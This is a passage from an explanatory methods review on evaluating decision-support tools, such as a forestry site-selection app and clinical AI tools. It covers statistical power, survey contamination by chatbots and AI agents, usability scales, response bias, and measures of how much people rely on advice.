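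Interview researchers often use a different stopping point, called saturation, when new conversations stop producing new themes. Caine (2016), in *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, points out that saturation is hard to plan for, because nobody knows beforehand when it will come, and hard to prove afterwards.

### Power, and why twenty decisions are not twenty people

An experiment that compares two versions of a tool usually needs more people than a search for faults. Its statistical power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers commonly aim for 80 percent power while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. They often measure the size of an effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals vary. For two equal groups,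 the required number is roughly:

participants per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 16 ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

*Bloom* (2025), a study of an app that uses a language model to help people change their behaviour, gives a worked example. An effect of d = 0.5 would need 128 participants in a comparison between two groups, but only 34 in a comparison of each person with themselves. For d = 0.3, the numbers rise to 352 and 90. The study had 54 participants, so it could reliably detect a difference between groups only if d was at least 0.78. (The d for changes within a person uses the variation in those changes, so equal values of d do not always mean equally large effects.)

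Yes-or-no outcomes can require even more participants. Suppose officers pick the better of two hillsides 50 percent of the time unaided, and a tool would raise this to 60 percent. If each officer makes one choice, an experiment with 80 percent power needs about 385 officers in each group, or 770 in total, which is more than three-quarters of ePSA's intended users.

The obvious remedy is to ask each officer for many choices. This helps, but less than the total suggests, because one officer's choices resemble each other. A cautious officer may reject most recommendations, and the twentieth rejection tells researchers little that the first ten did not. When researchers estimate an average, such as an agreement rate, they can allow for this with:

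effective number of observations = total decisions ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of decisions per officer, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) measures how alike one officer's decisions are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than decisions by different officers, and 1 if they are identical. Suppose 30 officers make 20 decisions each and ρ is 0.3. The 600 decisions give about as much information as 90 independent ones. Doubling the decisions to 40 each raises that number only to about 94, whereas doubling the officers to 60 raises it to about 179.

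The loss is smaller in within-subject experiments, but researchers still need an analysis that accounts for who made each decision, such as a mixed-effects model or one based on a single summary score for each officer. Otherwise they will report intervals that are too narrow. The same caution applies to cases. The 816 decisions in the emergency-care experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues came from 34 people and only 12 recorded cases, so more participants would not have shown how the display performs on other kinds of injury.

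### What HCI researchers do in practice

Caine examined all 465 manuscripts from the 2014 CHI conference. Sample sizes ranged from 1 to 916,000, but the most common was 12 and the median was 18. Seventy percent of the studies had fewer than 30 participants. The median was 15 for in-person studies and 77 for remote ones.

Caine argues that no number of participants is a threshold below which a study becomes invalid. Each extra participant adds some value, though less than the one before, and reviewers sometimes complain about sample size when their real objection is something else. This argument is reasonable for early work on new technology. But Caine also found that many quantitative studies had too few people for their purpose. The average in-person, within-subject experiment had 17 participants, which Caine says gives a power of 0.49 to find a large effect, but by the usual convention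 that is the power to find a medium effect (d = 0.5). The power to find a large one (d = 0.8) would be about 0.87. Such an experiment would therefore miss about half of all medium effects.

In *Small, Medium, Large?*, Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025) identified 1,692 CHI papers from 2019 to 2023 that reported statistical tests. They used a language model to extract the results, and could compare effect sizes from 599 papers. The median sample was 50 people for comparisons between groups and 28.5 for comparisons within people. A typical medium effect between groups was d = 0.44. A study with two groups of 25 has only about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size.

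The true position may be worse, because journals and conferences tend to publish significant results, and a small study reaches significance only when its estimate happens to be large. Ortloff and colleagues therefore expect the published effects to be exaggerated. Few researchers plan for this. Ortloff and colleagues cite a count in which only 5 of 519 experimental CHI papers used power analysis. The share was somewhat higher in usable security, where the Behavioural Security and Privacy Group (2025) found an advance power analysis in 8 of 74 quantitative papers from 2020 and 2021. An older review, *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020), found that almost no studies had the recommended power for small effects, even if one generously assumes that each study used its whole sample for a single test.

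Ortloff and colleagues offer their figures as a starting point for planning new studies, but *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* argues that there is no valid rationale for judging an effect by what is typical in a research field. This objection is strong for tools used in the field, because what HCI researchers usually find has no bearing on how many saplings a better site saves. A forest department would do better to decide what improvement would justify the cost of the app, and then recruit enough officers to detect it. Trials that count surviving trees need a separate sample-size calculation, because survival varies between sites as well as between officers.

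### Did a person write the answer?

A newer problem with online samples is that some answers come from AI. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave surveys about drones and privacy to 250 people in July and August 2025 and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between tabs. They suspected under 10 percent of participants on Prolific of using a language model for an open-ended answer, but over 80 percent on MTurk. These are estimates, because nobody knew for certain who had used one, and pasted text may have an innocent explanation. In a pilot described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45 percent of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, which sets only an upper limit on AI use.

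When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use. This is encouraging, but by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate is still about 6 percent. Blocking copy and paste on MTurk reduced suspected AI use but made the answers worse.

A person who gets help from a chatbot is different from an AI agent that completes the whole survey, as Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, emphasise. They were responding to Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, who warned that agents could undermine the whole method. Estimates of how many agents are already taking part conflict:

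- *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covered 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. It flagged 11 to 16 percent on MTurk and at most 1 percent elsewhere. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times as important.
- *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6 and 41 percent of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform. Among people tested in person, 2.4 percent failed.

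Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, funded the more reassuring study and built its detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Westwood objected that outsiders cannot check the results because they have no access to the tool. The study's lead author, Andrew Gordon of Prolific, said things were changing too quickly to predict even a couple of months ahead. A low rate in one of these studies is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in a survey next year.

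Studies of field tools can often avoid the worst of this by recruiting from an employer's staff list. An interviewer who phones a known forest guard and asks about a particular hillside has good reason to think the answers are the guard's own. A web form offers less protection, since the guard can ask a chatbot to fill in the comment box.

### Can simulated participants replace real ones?

Some researchers now deliberately use AI in place of participants. They give a language model a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old forest guard with a remote beat, and ask it to respond as that person would.

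The case for simulated participants is strongest when preparing a study. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a system that generates 50 simulated people with varied biographies and has them answer a draft question. The researcher then reads their reasoning for signs that different groups would interpret the question differently. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, also see a use for simulated answers in finding ambiguous wording and broken question sequences. Mistakes at this stage do little harm, because real guards will still answer the final version. If the model wrongly flags "medium suitability", the researcher loses a few minutes.

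Using simulated answers as findings is much riskier. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) summarises evidence that models can reproduce some experimental results and often the direction of an effect, but can distort its size. They are less reliable for interactions, where an effect differs between groups. A forest department would need to know both the size of the effect and how it differs between groups to decide whether an app is worth its cost and which officers should have it.

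Direct comparisons of simulated and real participants give further reason for caution. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) repeated a simulated experiment with real people and got very different results, partly because real people settled for text that was good enough. The simulation used GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, so a current model might come closer to the human results. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) found that models standing in for users of an interface produced misleading clicks and explanations, and that giving them detailed personas made only a superficial difference. It attributes most of these faults to how language models generate text, and expects them to persist unless developers specifically address them. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) simulated people's ratings of their own workload. It is more hopeful about using such ratings to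 refine designs, but concludes that simulation cannot yet fully replace participants.

A large simulated sample can also give a false impression of precision. With 10,000 simulated guards, the margin of error on an agreement rate would be at most one percentage point. But that margin would cover only the variation between runs of the model, and the simulated rate could be 30 points away from the real guards' rate every time. Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues suspect that simulations are least accurate for the people who are most expensive to reach. Forest guards in remote parts of Himachal Pradesh probably belong to that group, because few have written online about how they choose a hillside. The only way to find out whether a model can predict their answers is to ask a good sample of them.

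## What do answers to a usefulness questionnaire show?

Even with a perfect sample of forest guards, a questionnaire covers only what researchers ask. Some researchers use standard scales (sets of statements tested in earlier studies), and others write a single question about satisfaction or agreement. Both show what people are willing to say about a tool, which depends on the tool, the wording of the questions and who is asking.

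### How the standard scales work

The best-known measure of perceived usefulness comes from *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989). Respondents rate six statements on a 7-point scale between "likely" and "unlikely", and researchers usually average the ratings. The statements, which Sauro reproduces in *Measuring Usefulness*, are that using the product would let respondents accomplish tasks more quickly, improve their job performance, increase their productivity, enhance their effectiveness and make their job easier, and that they would find the product useful in their job. Six more statements measure ease of use.

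Davis developed the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) to explain why people take up some software and ignore the rest. As Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023) summarise it in *Technology Acceptance Model*, finding a technology useful and easy to use leads people to intend to use it, and that intention predicts whether they do. The model stops at use, so it does not predict whether using the software does any good.

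The statement "Using ePSA would improve my job performance" is ambiguous. The forest department judges its staff by how much they plant, so a guard could honestly give the top rating because the app speeds up the paperwork for a large planting, even if most of the saplings later die.

The System Usability Scale (SUS), which John Brooke devised in the 1980s, has ten statements about how pleasant and easy a system is to use. Respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Odd-numbered statements are favourable, so the researcher subtracts 1 from the rating. Even-numbered statements are unfavourable, so the researcher subtracts the rating from 5. The points add up to a maximum of 40, and multiplying by 2.5 gives a score out of 100. Here is one invented forest guard's score:

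| Statement (shortened) | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. I would like to use it frequently | 4 | 3 |
| 2. It is unnecessarily complex | 2 | 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 3 |
| 4. I would need a technical person's support | 3 | 2 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 3 | 2 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 |
| 7. Most people would learn it very quickly | 5 | 4 |
| 8. It is very cumbersome | 2 | 3 |
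| 9. I felt very confident using it | 4 | 3 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot before I could start | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 30 |

The guard's score is 30 × 2.5 = 75. This is not a percentage, so it doesn't mean that 75 percent of users are happy. None of the ten statements is about whether the advice is right, so an app that sent everyone to the wrong hillside could still score 100 if they found it easy to use.

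Alternating favourable and unfavourable statements protects against acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire says. Someone who ticks 5 for every statement gets 4 points for each favourable one and none for the unfavourable ones, for a total of 20 points and a score of 50. Davis's usefulness statements are all favourable, so the same answers would give a tool the highest possible score.

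### Reliable and valid, but for what?

Researchers like established scales because others have tested their reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently a scale measures whatever it measures. A common estimate is Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who agree with one statement also agree with the rest. If the statements vary by similar amounts, it is roughly:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

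Here k is the number of statements and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. Davis reported an alpha of 0.98 for usefulness and 0.94 for ease of use. With six statements, an alpha of 0.98 implies an average correlation of about 0.89, so people who thought a program made them more productive nearly always thought it made them more effective too. That is to be expected, because the two statements mean almost the same thing. A researcher can therefore get a high alpha by wording the same question in six ways.

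A scale is valid if it measures what the researcher says it measures. One test is whether answers to the usefulness statements correlate more strongly with each other than with answers to the ease-of-use statements. *Perceived Usefulness, Ease of Use, and Usage of Information Technology*, a replication of Davis's work, found both scales reliable and valid when 73 people rated three popular office programs. Because this kind of test compares answers only with other answers, it can show that the scale captures a belief about usefulness, but not whether that belief matches measured outcomes such as time taken or the number of trees still alive.

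A single question is quicker to ask, but the researcher can't check the answers for consistency, and the exact wording matters more. "Do you agree with the recommendation?" is about the advice, while "Did it help you?" is about the difference the advice made. For example, a guard might disagree with a score but walk the site again because of it and find a better spot 200 metres away. That guard could answer no to the first question and yes to the second.

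Rana and Varshney read the 86.67 percent agreement rate in the ePSA survey as a sign of the engine's "higher reliability". The rate counts all 26 favourable answers equally, but the comments behind them vary a lot as evidence. The divisional forest officer at Sangrah had tried the app in several places and found that it rated good soil as medium and rocky patches lower, which is a small test of the advice. A guard at Bijhari approved of the app because it contained all the criteria for choosing a site, which is closer to endorsing the criteria.

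A more informative survey would have asked each official two questions about one recent site: where they would have planted without the score, and what they learned from the score. The answers would still depend on memory, but an official couldn't answer these questions just by being agreeable.

### Do people use what they call useful?

If the TAM is right, ratings should at least predict who will use a tool. Davis found a correlation of 0.63 between perceived usefulness and current use, compared with 0.45 for ease of use. However, Davis relied on people's own reports of their use.

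People's stated intention to use a program is less closely related to their use of it when the two are measured further apart. For *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw gave 107 people a one-hour introduction to a program and asked whether they intended to use it. The answers had a correlation of 0.35 with use 14 weeks later. When the researchers asked again at the end of the 14 weeks, the correlation was 0.63.

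Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so 0.35 corresponds to only 12 percent. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.35 also means that when two users are picked at random, the one with the stronger intention will use the program more about 61 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.63, that figure would be about 72 percent, and with no correlation, 50 percent.

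Self-reported use can also inflate the correlation between usefulness and use, because the same person reports both. In an invented example, the true correlation is 0.3, but people's mood when they fill in the form accounts for a fifth of the variation in each set of answers. The observed correlation would be 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.44, and nearly half of it would come from mood.

Software logs avoid this problem, but TAM researchers have seldom used them. In the meta-analysis *Technology acceptance*, Yousafzai, Foxall and Pallister (2007) found that most empirical work on the model had focused on intention and its effect on self-reported use, and they questioned whether that focus was warranted. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* (1996), an early exception, measured actual use of an e-mail system and concluded that self-reports may be a poor substitute.

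The broadest check is a systematic review by Turner, Kitchenham and colleagues (2010), *Does the Technology Acceptance Model predict Actual Use?* They found 79 relevant studies and counted how many reported a significant link between the model's variables and actual use, whether self-reported or logged. Intention to use was likely to correlate with actual use, but perceived usefulness and ease of use were less likely to. Counting significant results is crude because it ignores how strong each link is, and small studies can miss real links. Even so, the review gives little support for predicting use from a usefulness score.

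Yousafzai and colleagues also ask whether the model holds equally where use is mandatory. This matters for a government app because a divisional officer could order every guard to submit an ePSA report. The logs would then show full use regardless of what the guards thought, so usefulness ratings can predict use only where people are free to stop using the tool.

### Two recent surveys of clinicians

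*Usability and Usefulness of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support Software* (Herter, Khuc and colleagues, 2026) reports both ratings and logs for a tool used in Dutch primary care to help treat urinary tract infections. A general practitioner (GP) or an assistant entered a patient's characteristics, and the software displayed the expected results of each treatment in similar past patients. After a four-month trial in 2018, the researchers sent a questionnaire to all 263 users.

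Questionnaire answers came from 30 of the 34 practices that had used the software (88 percent), but from only 67 of the 263 people (25 percent). The 25 percent figure matters more, because a practice counted as responding if a single person replied. According to the logs, 110 of the 263 people never used the software. The practices that used it each entered between 1 and 123 patients.

The scores fall steadily as the questions move from the information to its effects:

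| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I could understand how the predictions were made | 73% (45 of 62) |
| I trusted the outputs | 68% (42 of 62) |
| The output is useful in addition to the guidelines | 65% (40 of 62) |
| The information helped me make decisions | 52% (33 of 64) |
| I would use it in future if it covered the most common diagnoses | 46% (27 of 59) |

Sixty-six percent of respondents were unsure whether the tool had improved patient outcomes. This was probably a sensible answer, because one GP may see too few patients to notice an improvement. If a GP treats ten patients and the success rate rises from 70 to 80 percent, one more patient recovers, and chance could easily hide that difference. A companion study of the same practices found a statistically significant improvement in treatment success, so users' doubts are not evidence that the tool failed.

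The outcome question was well worded, but most respondents had no way of knowing the answer. Herter and colleagues used an online tool that predicts the quality of a survey question from its wording, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Using the system improved patient outcomes" scored 0.78, about the same as the other questions.

Respondents interpreted some questions in different ways. Only 14 percent said they had used the system while interacting with patients, but in many practices an assistant entered the data and the GP then used the result. Work could be divided similarly in forestry. If a guard runs the app and a range officer picks the site, a survey of guards would miss the person who makes the decision.

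A much smaller survey produced much higher scores. Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, tested an AI assistant that answers doctors' clinical questions with cited sources. In October 2025, 25 doctors and 4 medical students in Portugal used it for five working days. In a daily diary, they rated time saved at 4.27 out of 5 and help with decisions at 4.16. Twenty-eight of them filled in the diary at least once, but the number of daily entries fell from 27 on the first day to 12 on the fifth.

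At the end, 16 of the 29 rated how likely they were to recommend the tool, from 0 to 10. The Net Promoter Score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. Thirteen gave a 9 or 10 and nobody gave less than 7, for a score of 81. Corga da Silva and colleagues calculated that the score would have been 45 if the 13 people who did not answer had all given a 7 or 8, and 0 if they had all given a 6 or below.

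Twenty-six participants stated their role: 12 attending physicians, 6 residents, 4 students, 3 consultants and one head of service. Some of these groups are very small. The head of service gave 4.40 for time saved but 2.40 for help with decisions. As the researchers point out, one person's ratings are not reliable evidence about heads of service in general. They do illustrate that a tool can speed up someone's work without improving their decisions, a difference that a single question about usefulness would hide.

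The wording may have raised the scores, because participants were rating favorable statements. Each day, they rated how far they agreed that DR. INFO had saved them time and helped them improve their decisions. When the researchers instead asked what they liked least, half of the 16 said it was slow, and six said its answers were too general. Nobody checked whether DR. INFO's answers were correct, which Corga da Silva and colleagues call the study's most significant limitation.

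### Preferring the interviewer's version

All the researchers on the DR. INFO study work for the company that makes the tool, and two of the researchers on the Dutch study had worked for the maker of theirs. Such ties are common because the people who build a tool are usually the ones who want to evaluate it. They also create a risk of response bias, a systematic gap between what participants say and what they think.

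*Yours is Better!* (Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2012) measured how much people favor technology they associate with the interviewer, using 450 short interviews in Bangalore, India. In 200 of them, the interviewer played the same video clip on two identical phones and said that one phone used "my new player". Only 56 people correctly said that the two looked the same. The interviewer's phone was preferred by 103 people, about 2.5 times as many as the 41 who preferred the other.

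The ratio varied with the interviewer and the participants. When a foreign interviewer with a translator spoke to auto-rickshaw drivers, 35 preferred the interviewer's phone and 7 preferred the other, a ratio of 5 to 1. The ratio was about 2 to 1 for the other combinations of interviewer and participant. With 50 people in each group, the difference between the foreign and local interviewers could have been due to chance.

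A further 250 interviews used a visibly worse video, with a much lower resolution and half the frame rate. Fifty people took part in each condition:

| Participants | Whose player showed the worse video? | Preferred worse video | Preferred better video | Same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickshaw drivers | Nobody's | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Rickshaw drivers | Local interviewer's | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Rickshaw drivers | Foreign interviewer's | 27 | 19 | 4 |
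| Students | Nobody's | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | Foreign interviewer's | 10 | 38 | 2 |

This time the difference between the two interviewers was statistically significant, but barely. A company that sent the foreign interviewer to the drivers might have concluded that the worse video was better, while one that sent the local interviewer would have leaned towards the opposite conclusion.

Many participants gave detailed reasons. One student, comparing two identical clips, praised the interviewer's clip for its "better frame rate". Dell and colleagues infer that participants seem to have believed they saw a difference, and were not just being polite. If so, an answer can be biased even when the participant explains it thoughtfully, and promising confidentiality would not remove the bias.

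The experiment is a limited guide to field tools. The interviews lasted two or three minutes and the answers had no consequences. A guard who has patrolled a hillside for years, by contrast, has firm opinions about it. All the participants were men and both interviewers were women. Because a translator was present, we also can't tell how much of the larger bias came from the interviewer's status.

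### The pull of "new" and "AI"

The interviewer's script in Bangalore called the player "new" as well as "my", so novelty may partly explain the answers. Ma, Hiniker and Wobbrock (2026) tested novelty separately in *Quantifying the Novelty Bias when Evaluating Interactive Prototypes*. They gave 48 people pairs of mice, keyboards, search engines and AI chatbots. The two items in each pair worked identically and differed only in details such as colour and font, and in whether they were labelled "old" or "new". They counterbalanced both the order and the labels.

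Up to 77 percent of participants preferred the version labeled "new", depending on the pair. Ratings of the search engine rose by up to 7.1 percent when it was labeled "new". Participants who were keen on technology were no less susceptible to the effect than others.

Performance also improved slightly. People missed the target 9.7 percent less often with the "new" mouse and made up to 7.2 percent fewer errors on the "new" keyboard. If people try harder with something new, a short performance test can also make the tool look better than it is, even though researchers often treat measured performance as a safeguard against biased opinions.

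The label "AI" can have a similar effect, which researchers call a placebo effect because the benefit comes from the expectation. Ma and colleagues describe an experiment by Kosch and others in which telling participants that a system had sophisticated adaptive AI changed their expectations and ratings, although the system gave them no actual support. In an experiment by Denisova and Cairns, players perceived better AI in a game that had no adaptive AI. The label could have the opposite effect on practitioners who distrust AI.

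ePSA was both new and labelled as AI. The survey took place in the app's first season, and Rana and Varshney argue that its "AI-based assessments" were useful beyond the information it provided, although machine learning supplies only a tenth of the score. It would be easy to test how much the AI label matters by telling half of the guards that the same score comes from "the department's site checklist" and comparing the two groups' ratings.

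### When a senior colleague built the tool

The ePSA survey concealed Rana's identity and left out direct subordinates. These were sensible precautions, since a guard has obvious reasons not to criticise a superior's project, but they did not hide that the app belongs to the department. Several officials praised the app for showing their work to higher officers, so they were thinking about the hierarchy and could reasonably have assumed that higher officers would see their answers too.

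Bias could also have made some answers more negative. If the four officials who disagreed had accepted that the app was right to reject their land, they might have had to admit that they had chosen a poor site. Officials also complained freely about crashes and missing features, which suggests that they were not too frightened to criticise.

A rough calculation shows how much politeness might matter. Suppose everyone who truly agrees says so, and a fraction b of those who disagree also claim to agree. Then:

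observed agreement = true agreement + b × (1 − true agreement)

The video experiment gives a rough idea of the size of b. When neither video was linked to an interviewer, 46 of 50 rickshaw drivers did not prefer the worse one. Linking the worse video to the local interviewer raised the number who preferred it by 14, so b was about 0.3 (14/46). Linking it to the foreign interviewer raised the number by 23, so b was 0.5 (23/46). If forest officials responded the same way, an observed agreement of 87 percent would mean true agreement of about 81 percent with the lower b, or 73 percent with the higher one.

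Forest officials' deference to a department could be stronger or weaker than the deference seen among rickshaw drivers. But true agreement would fall to half only if b were 0.73, meaning that nearly three-quarters of dissenters hid their opinion. Response bias therefore probably inflated the ePSA figure but did not create the majority.

### Reducing the bias

Dell and colleagues advise interviewers to distance themselves from the design they are testing. The simplest way is to use an outside interviewer, such as a university student with no stake in the app, but this works only if participants believe the interviewer is independent. A guard who gets a call from a stranger about a departmental app may suspect an inspection. Dell and colleagues cite research in rural Kenya in which people admitted lying to interviewers they did not know.

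Anonymity helps people who are afraid to voice criticism, but it is difficult to provide in a small organisation. Rana and Varshney print each official's post and beat beside the quotation, which would identify most of them to colleagues. Herter and colleagues linked every response to the respondent's software username. This lets a researcher compare what people said with what they did, but it may also make people more careful about what they say. An outside body could hold the list that connects names to code numbers, so the toolmaker sees only the codes.

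A sham comparison also deals with sincere bias. Researchers could show guards two similar-looking suitability maps, one with real scores and one with scores shuffled among nearby cells, without telling them which is which. If guards agreed with 85 percent of the real scores and 70 percent of the shuffled ones, only 15 percentage points of their agreement would depend on what the app had calculated. A careless shuffle would put trees on a cliff, and guards would recognize the sham map. The exercise should also use past plantings or imaginary cases so that nobody plants real saplings based on shuffled scores.

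In a forced choice, participants must pick one of two options, so they cannot simply agree with a statement. This format would work well for comparing two unlabelled maps. But when the options are equal, it makes people report preferences they do not have. In Bangalore, where the options were equal, a forced choice would have removed the only correct answer, which was that neither was better.

Novelty wears off, so a survey after a full planting season should be more trustworthy than one after the first week. But survivorship bias also grows as guards give up on the app, and those who still use it may have forgotten what they would have done without it.

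Dell and colleagues go further and recommend against using subjective opinions as a primary method of evaluation. This seems too strong when the aim is to find out why guards avoid an app, because the guards' opinions are part of the explanation. But the advice to collect facts is sound for judging whether the app helps guards choose sites, because politeness is much less likely to affect a record of where the crew planted.

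## What does it show when practitioners change their site?

A record of where a crew planted is evidence of an app's influence only if researchers also know where the officer would have planted without it. To find out, they usually have the officer record a first choice, see the recommendation and then record a final choice. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the officer as the judge and the app as the advisor. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used this design.

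In a field study, the app should save the officer's first choice before it displays any ratings. Otherwise the officer could look at the ratings, enter the recommended hillside, and appear to have needed no advice.

### Three measures of influence

Researchers can summarise the results of a two-step study in three ways:

agreement rate = final choices that match the recommendation ÷ all final choices

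switch fraction = moves to the recommendation ÷ cases where the recommendation differs from the first choice

weight of advice = (final − initial) ÷ (advice − initial)

In a hypothetical example, ten officers each choose a site and then see an app's recommendation. The app recommends the site they had already chosen to six of them and a different site to the other four, one of whom moves to the recommended site. Seven of the ten end up where the app recommended, so the agreement rate is 70 percent. Only one of the four who were recommended a different site moved, so the switch fraction is 25 percent.

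When the decision is a number, the weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice. If an officer plans to plant 1,000 saplings per hectare, an app advises 600 and the officer settles on 900, the weight is (900 − 1,000) ÷ (600 − 1,000) = 0.25. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review prints this fraction upside down, which would give 4.) The measure becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the divisor is tiny. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), an experiment on forecasting, therefore excluded cases where the two differed by less than five units and limited the ratio to between 0 and 1. The average weight was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. A regression that gave more influence to large differences gave 0.55 for both,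 so published weights are comparable only if researchers calculated them in the same way.

Not every site change is a switch, because an officer who sees a poor rating may move to a third place that nobody recommended. Advice can also steer people away from an option without naming a better one. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), one version of an AI listed treatment plans to avoid. When it wrongly listed a good plan, the share of participants choosing the plans it mentioned fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent. A low ePSA rating also counts against one site without recommending another. For such a tool, researchers could define a switch as a move to any cell with a higher rating.

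By that definition, ePSA's switch fraction was probably low. If each of the app's 201 users assessed one site, and these sites resembled the season's sites overall, the app would have rated about 133 of them as unsuitable or of low suitability. The 11 reported moves would then give a switch fraction of about 8 percent. However, some crews had already planted, so the fraction was probably higher among officers who could still move.

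### Agreement without influence

If nobody leaves a site that the app also recommends, the agreement rate has two parts:

agreement rate = initial overlap + (1 − initial overlap) × switch fraction

The initial overlap is the share of officers whose first choice already matched the recommendation. It is usually safe to assume that these officers kept their choice. In a small pre-study for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), none of ten students changed an answer that the advice supported.

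Researchers who record only final choices cannot tell how many officers switched to the recommended site. An agreement rate of 76 percent could mean that half of the officers had already chosen that site and 52 percent of the others switched to it, or that 76 percent had already chosen it and none of the others switched.

The agreement rate can be much higher than the switch fraction. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eight of them used a two-step design, and their final answers matched the AI's on 89 percent of the findings. But they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, equal to about 5 percent of the number that had initially differed from it. The AI marked only 11 percent of the findings as present, so a radiologist who answered "absent" every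 time would also have matched it on 89 percent. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which gave people advice from several AIs at once, found a smaller but still wide gap. In one task where the AIs were divided, the agreement rate was 67 percent and the switch fraction was 21 percent.

Recording a first choice can also change how people respond to advice. Fogliato and colleagues' other 11 radiologists saw the AI's answers from the start. They marked 71 percent of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 65 percent in the two-step group, and rated its advice more useful. People may defend an answer they have committed to, or they may rely on whatever they see first. A guard who normally sees the ratings as soon as ePSA opens might therefore follow them more often than a two-step study suggests.

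If asking officers for a first choice would disturb their work, researchers can use a control group to estimate how often officers would choose the recommended site without the app. If 50 percent of officers without the app plant where it would have recommended, and 76 percent of those with it do, the estimated switch fraction among officers who would otherwise have planted elsewhere is (76 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 52 percent. This works only if the two groups have similar land and habits, and it cannot identify which officers switched.

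A control group also helps once people have learned from the tool. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) found that people who constantly saw an algorithm's advice learned to imitate its past predictions. After a few seasons, a guard might pick well-rated sites without opening the app, so the switch fraction would fall even though the app still influenced where the guard planted.

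### The same switches can help or harm

A switch fraction measures how often people move, but not whether they move to better sites. Consider 100 officers, 60 of whom first choose a good site. The tool disagrees with 50 of the 100. It offers a good site to 30 officers whose own site was poor, and a poor site to 20 whose own site was good. Two groups of officers might respond as follows:

| | Group A | Group B |
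|---|---|---|
| Moved from a poor site to a good one | 18 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Moved from a good site to a poor one | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Switch fraction | 26 of 50 (52%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Agreement rate | 76% | 76% |
| Good sites before advice | 60 | 60 |
| Good sites after advice | 70 | 58 |

Group A gains ten good sites and Group B loses two, although both groups have the same switch fraction and the same agreement rate. Group A does better because it shows more appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is better than one's own choice and rejecting it when it is worse.

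Ten of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used an approach from 2023 that measures how often people accept correct advice separately from how often they reject wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) defines relative AI reliance as the share of people with a wrong initial answer who switch when the advice is correct. This share is 60 percent (18 of 30) in Group A and 40 percent in Group B. Relative self-reliance is the share of people with a right initial answer who keep it when the advice is wrong, which is 60 percent (12 of 20) in Group A and 30 percent in Group B.

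Another ten studies used an older method, which considers only final choices and counts every acceptance of bad advice as over-reliance. This counts mistakes that people had already made as effects of the tool. In the example, the tool also recommends the poor sites that ten officers had already chosen. Group A therefore accepts bad advice 18 times, but the advice changes the choice in only eight of those cases.

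Scores based on final choices can also reward people for simply following the AI. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI that was right in 75 percent of trials. As the researchers added detail to its advice, the share of trials in which participants relied on it appropriately rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent, but someone who followed it every time would have scored 75 percent. Participants had become more willing to follow the AI, but no better at telling when it was wrong.

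Most people seem to stick with their own answer too often. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements on matters such as skin cancer and fake videos. When the AI contradicted people's first answer, they adopted its advice only 34 percent of the time if it was correct and 20 percent if it was incorrect. In every 100 cases, the AI disagreed correctly in about 21 and wrongly in about 13. Switching therefore corrected about seven answers and spoiled two or three, whereas always following the AI would have corrected about 21 and spoiled about 13.

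The correct answers were not especially hard to find. In 71 percent of the cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong, a second person judging without advice also gave the correct answer.

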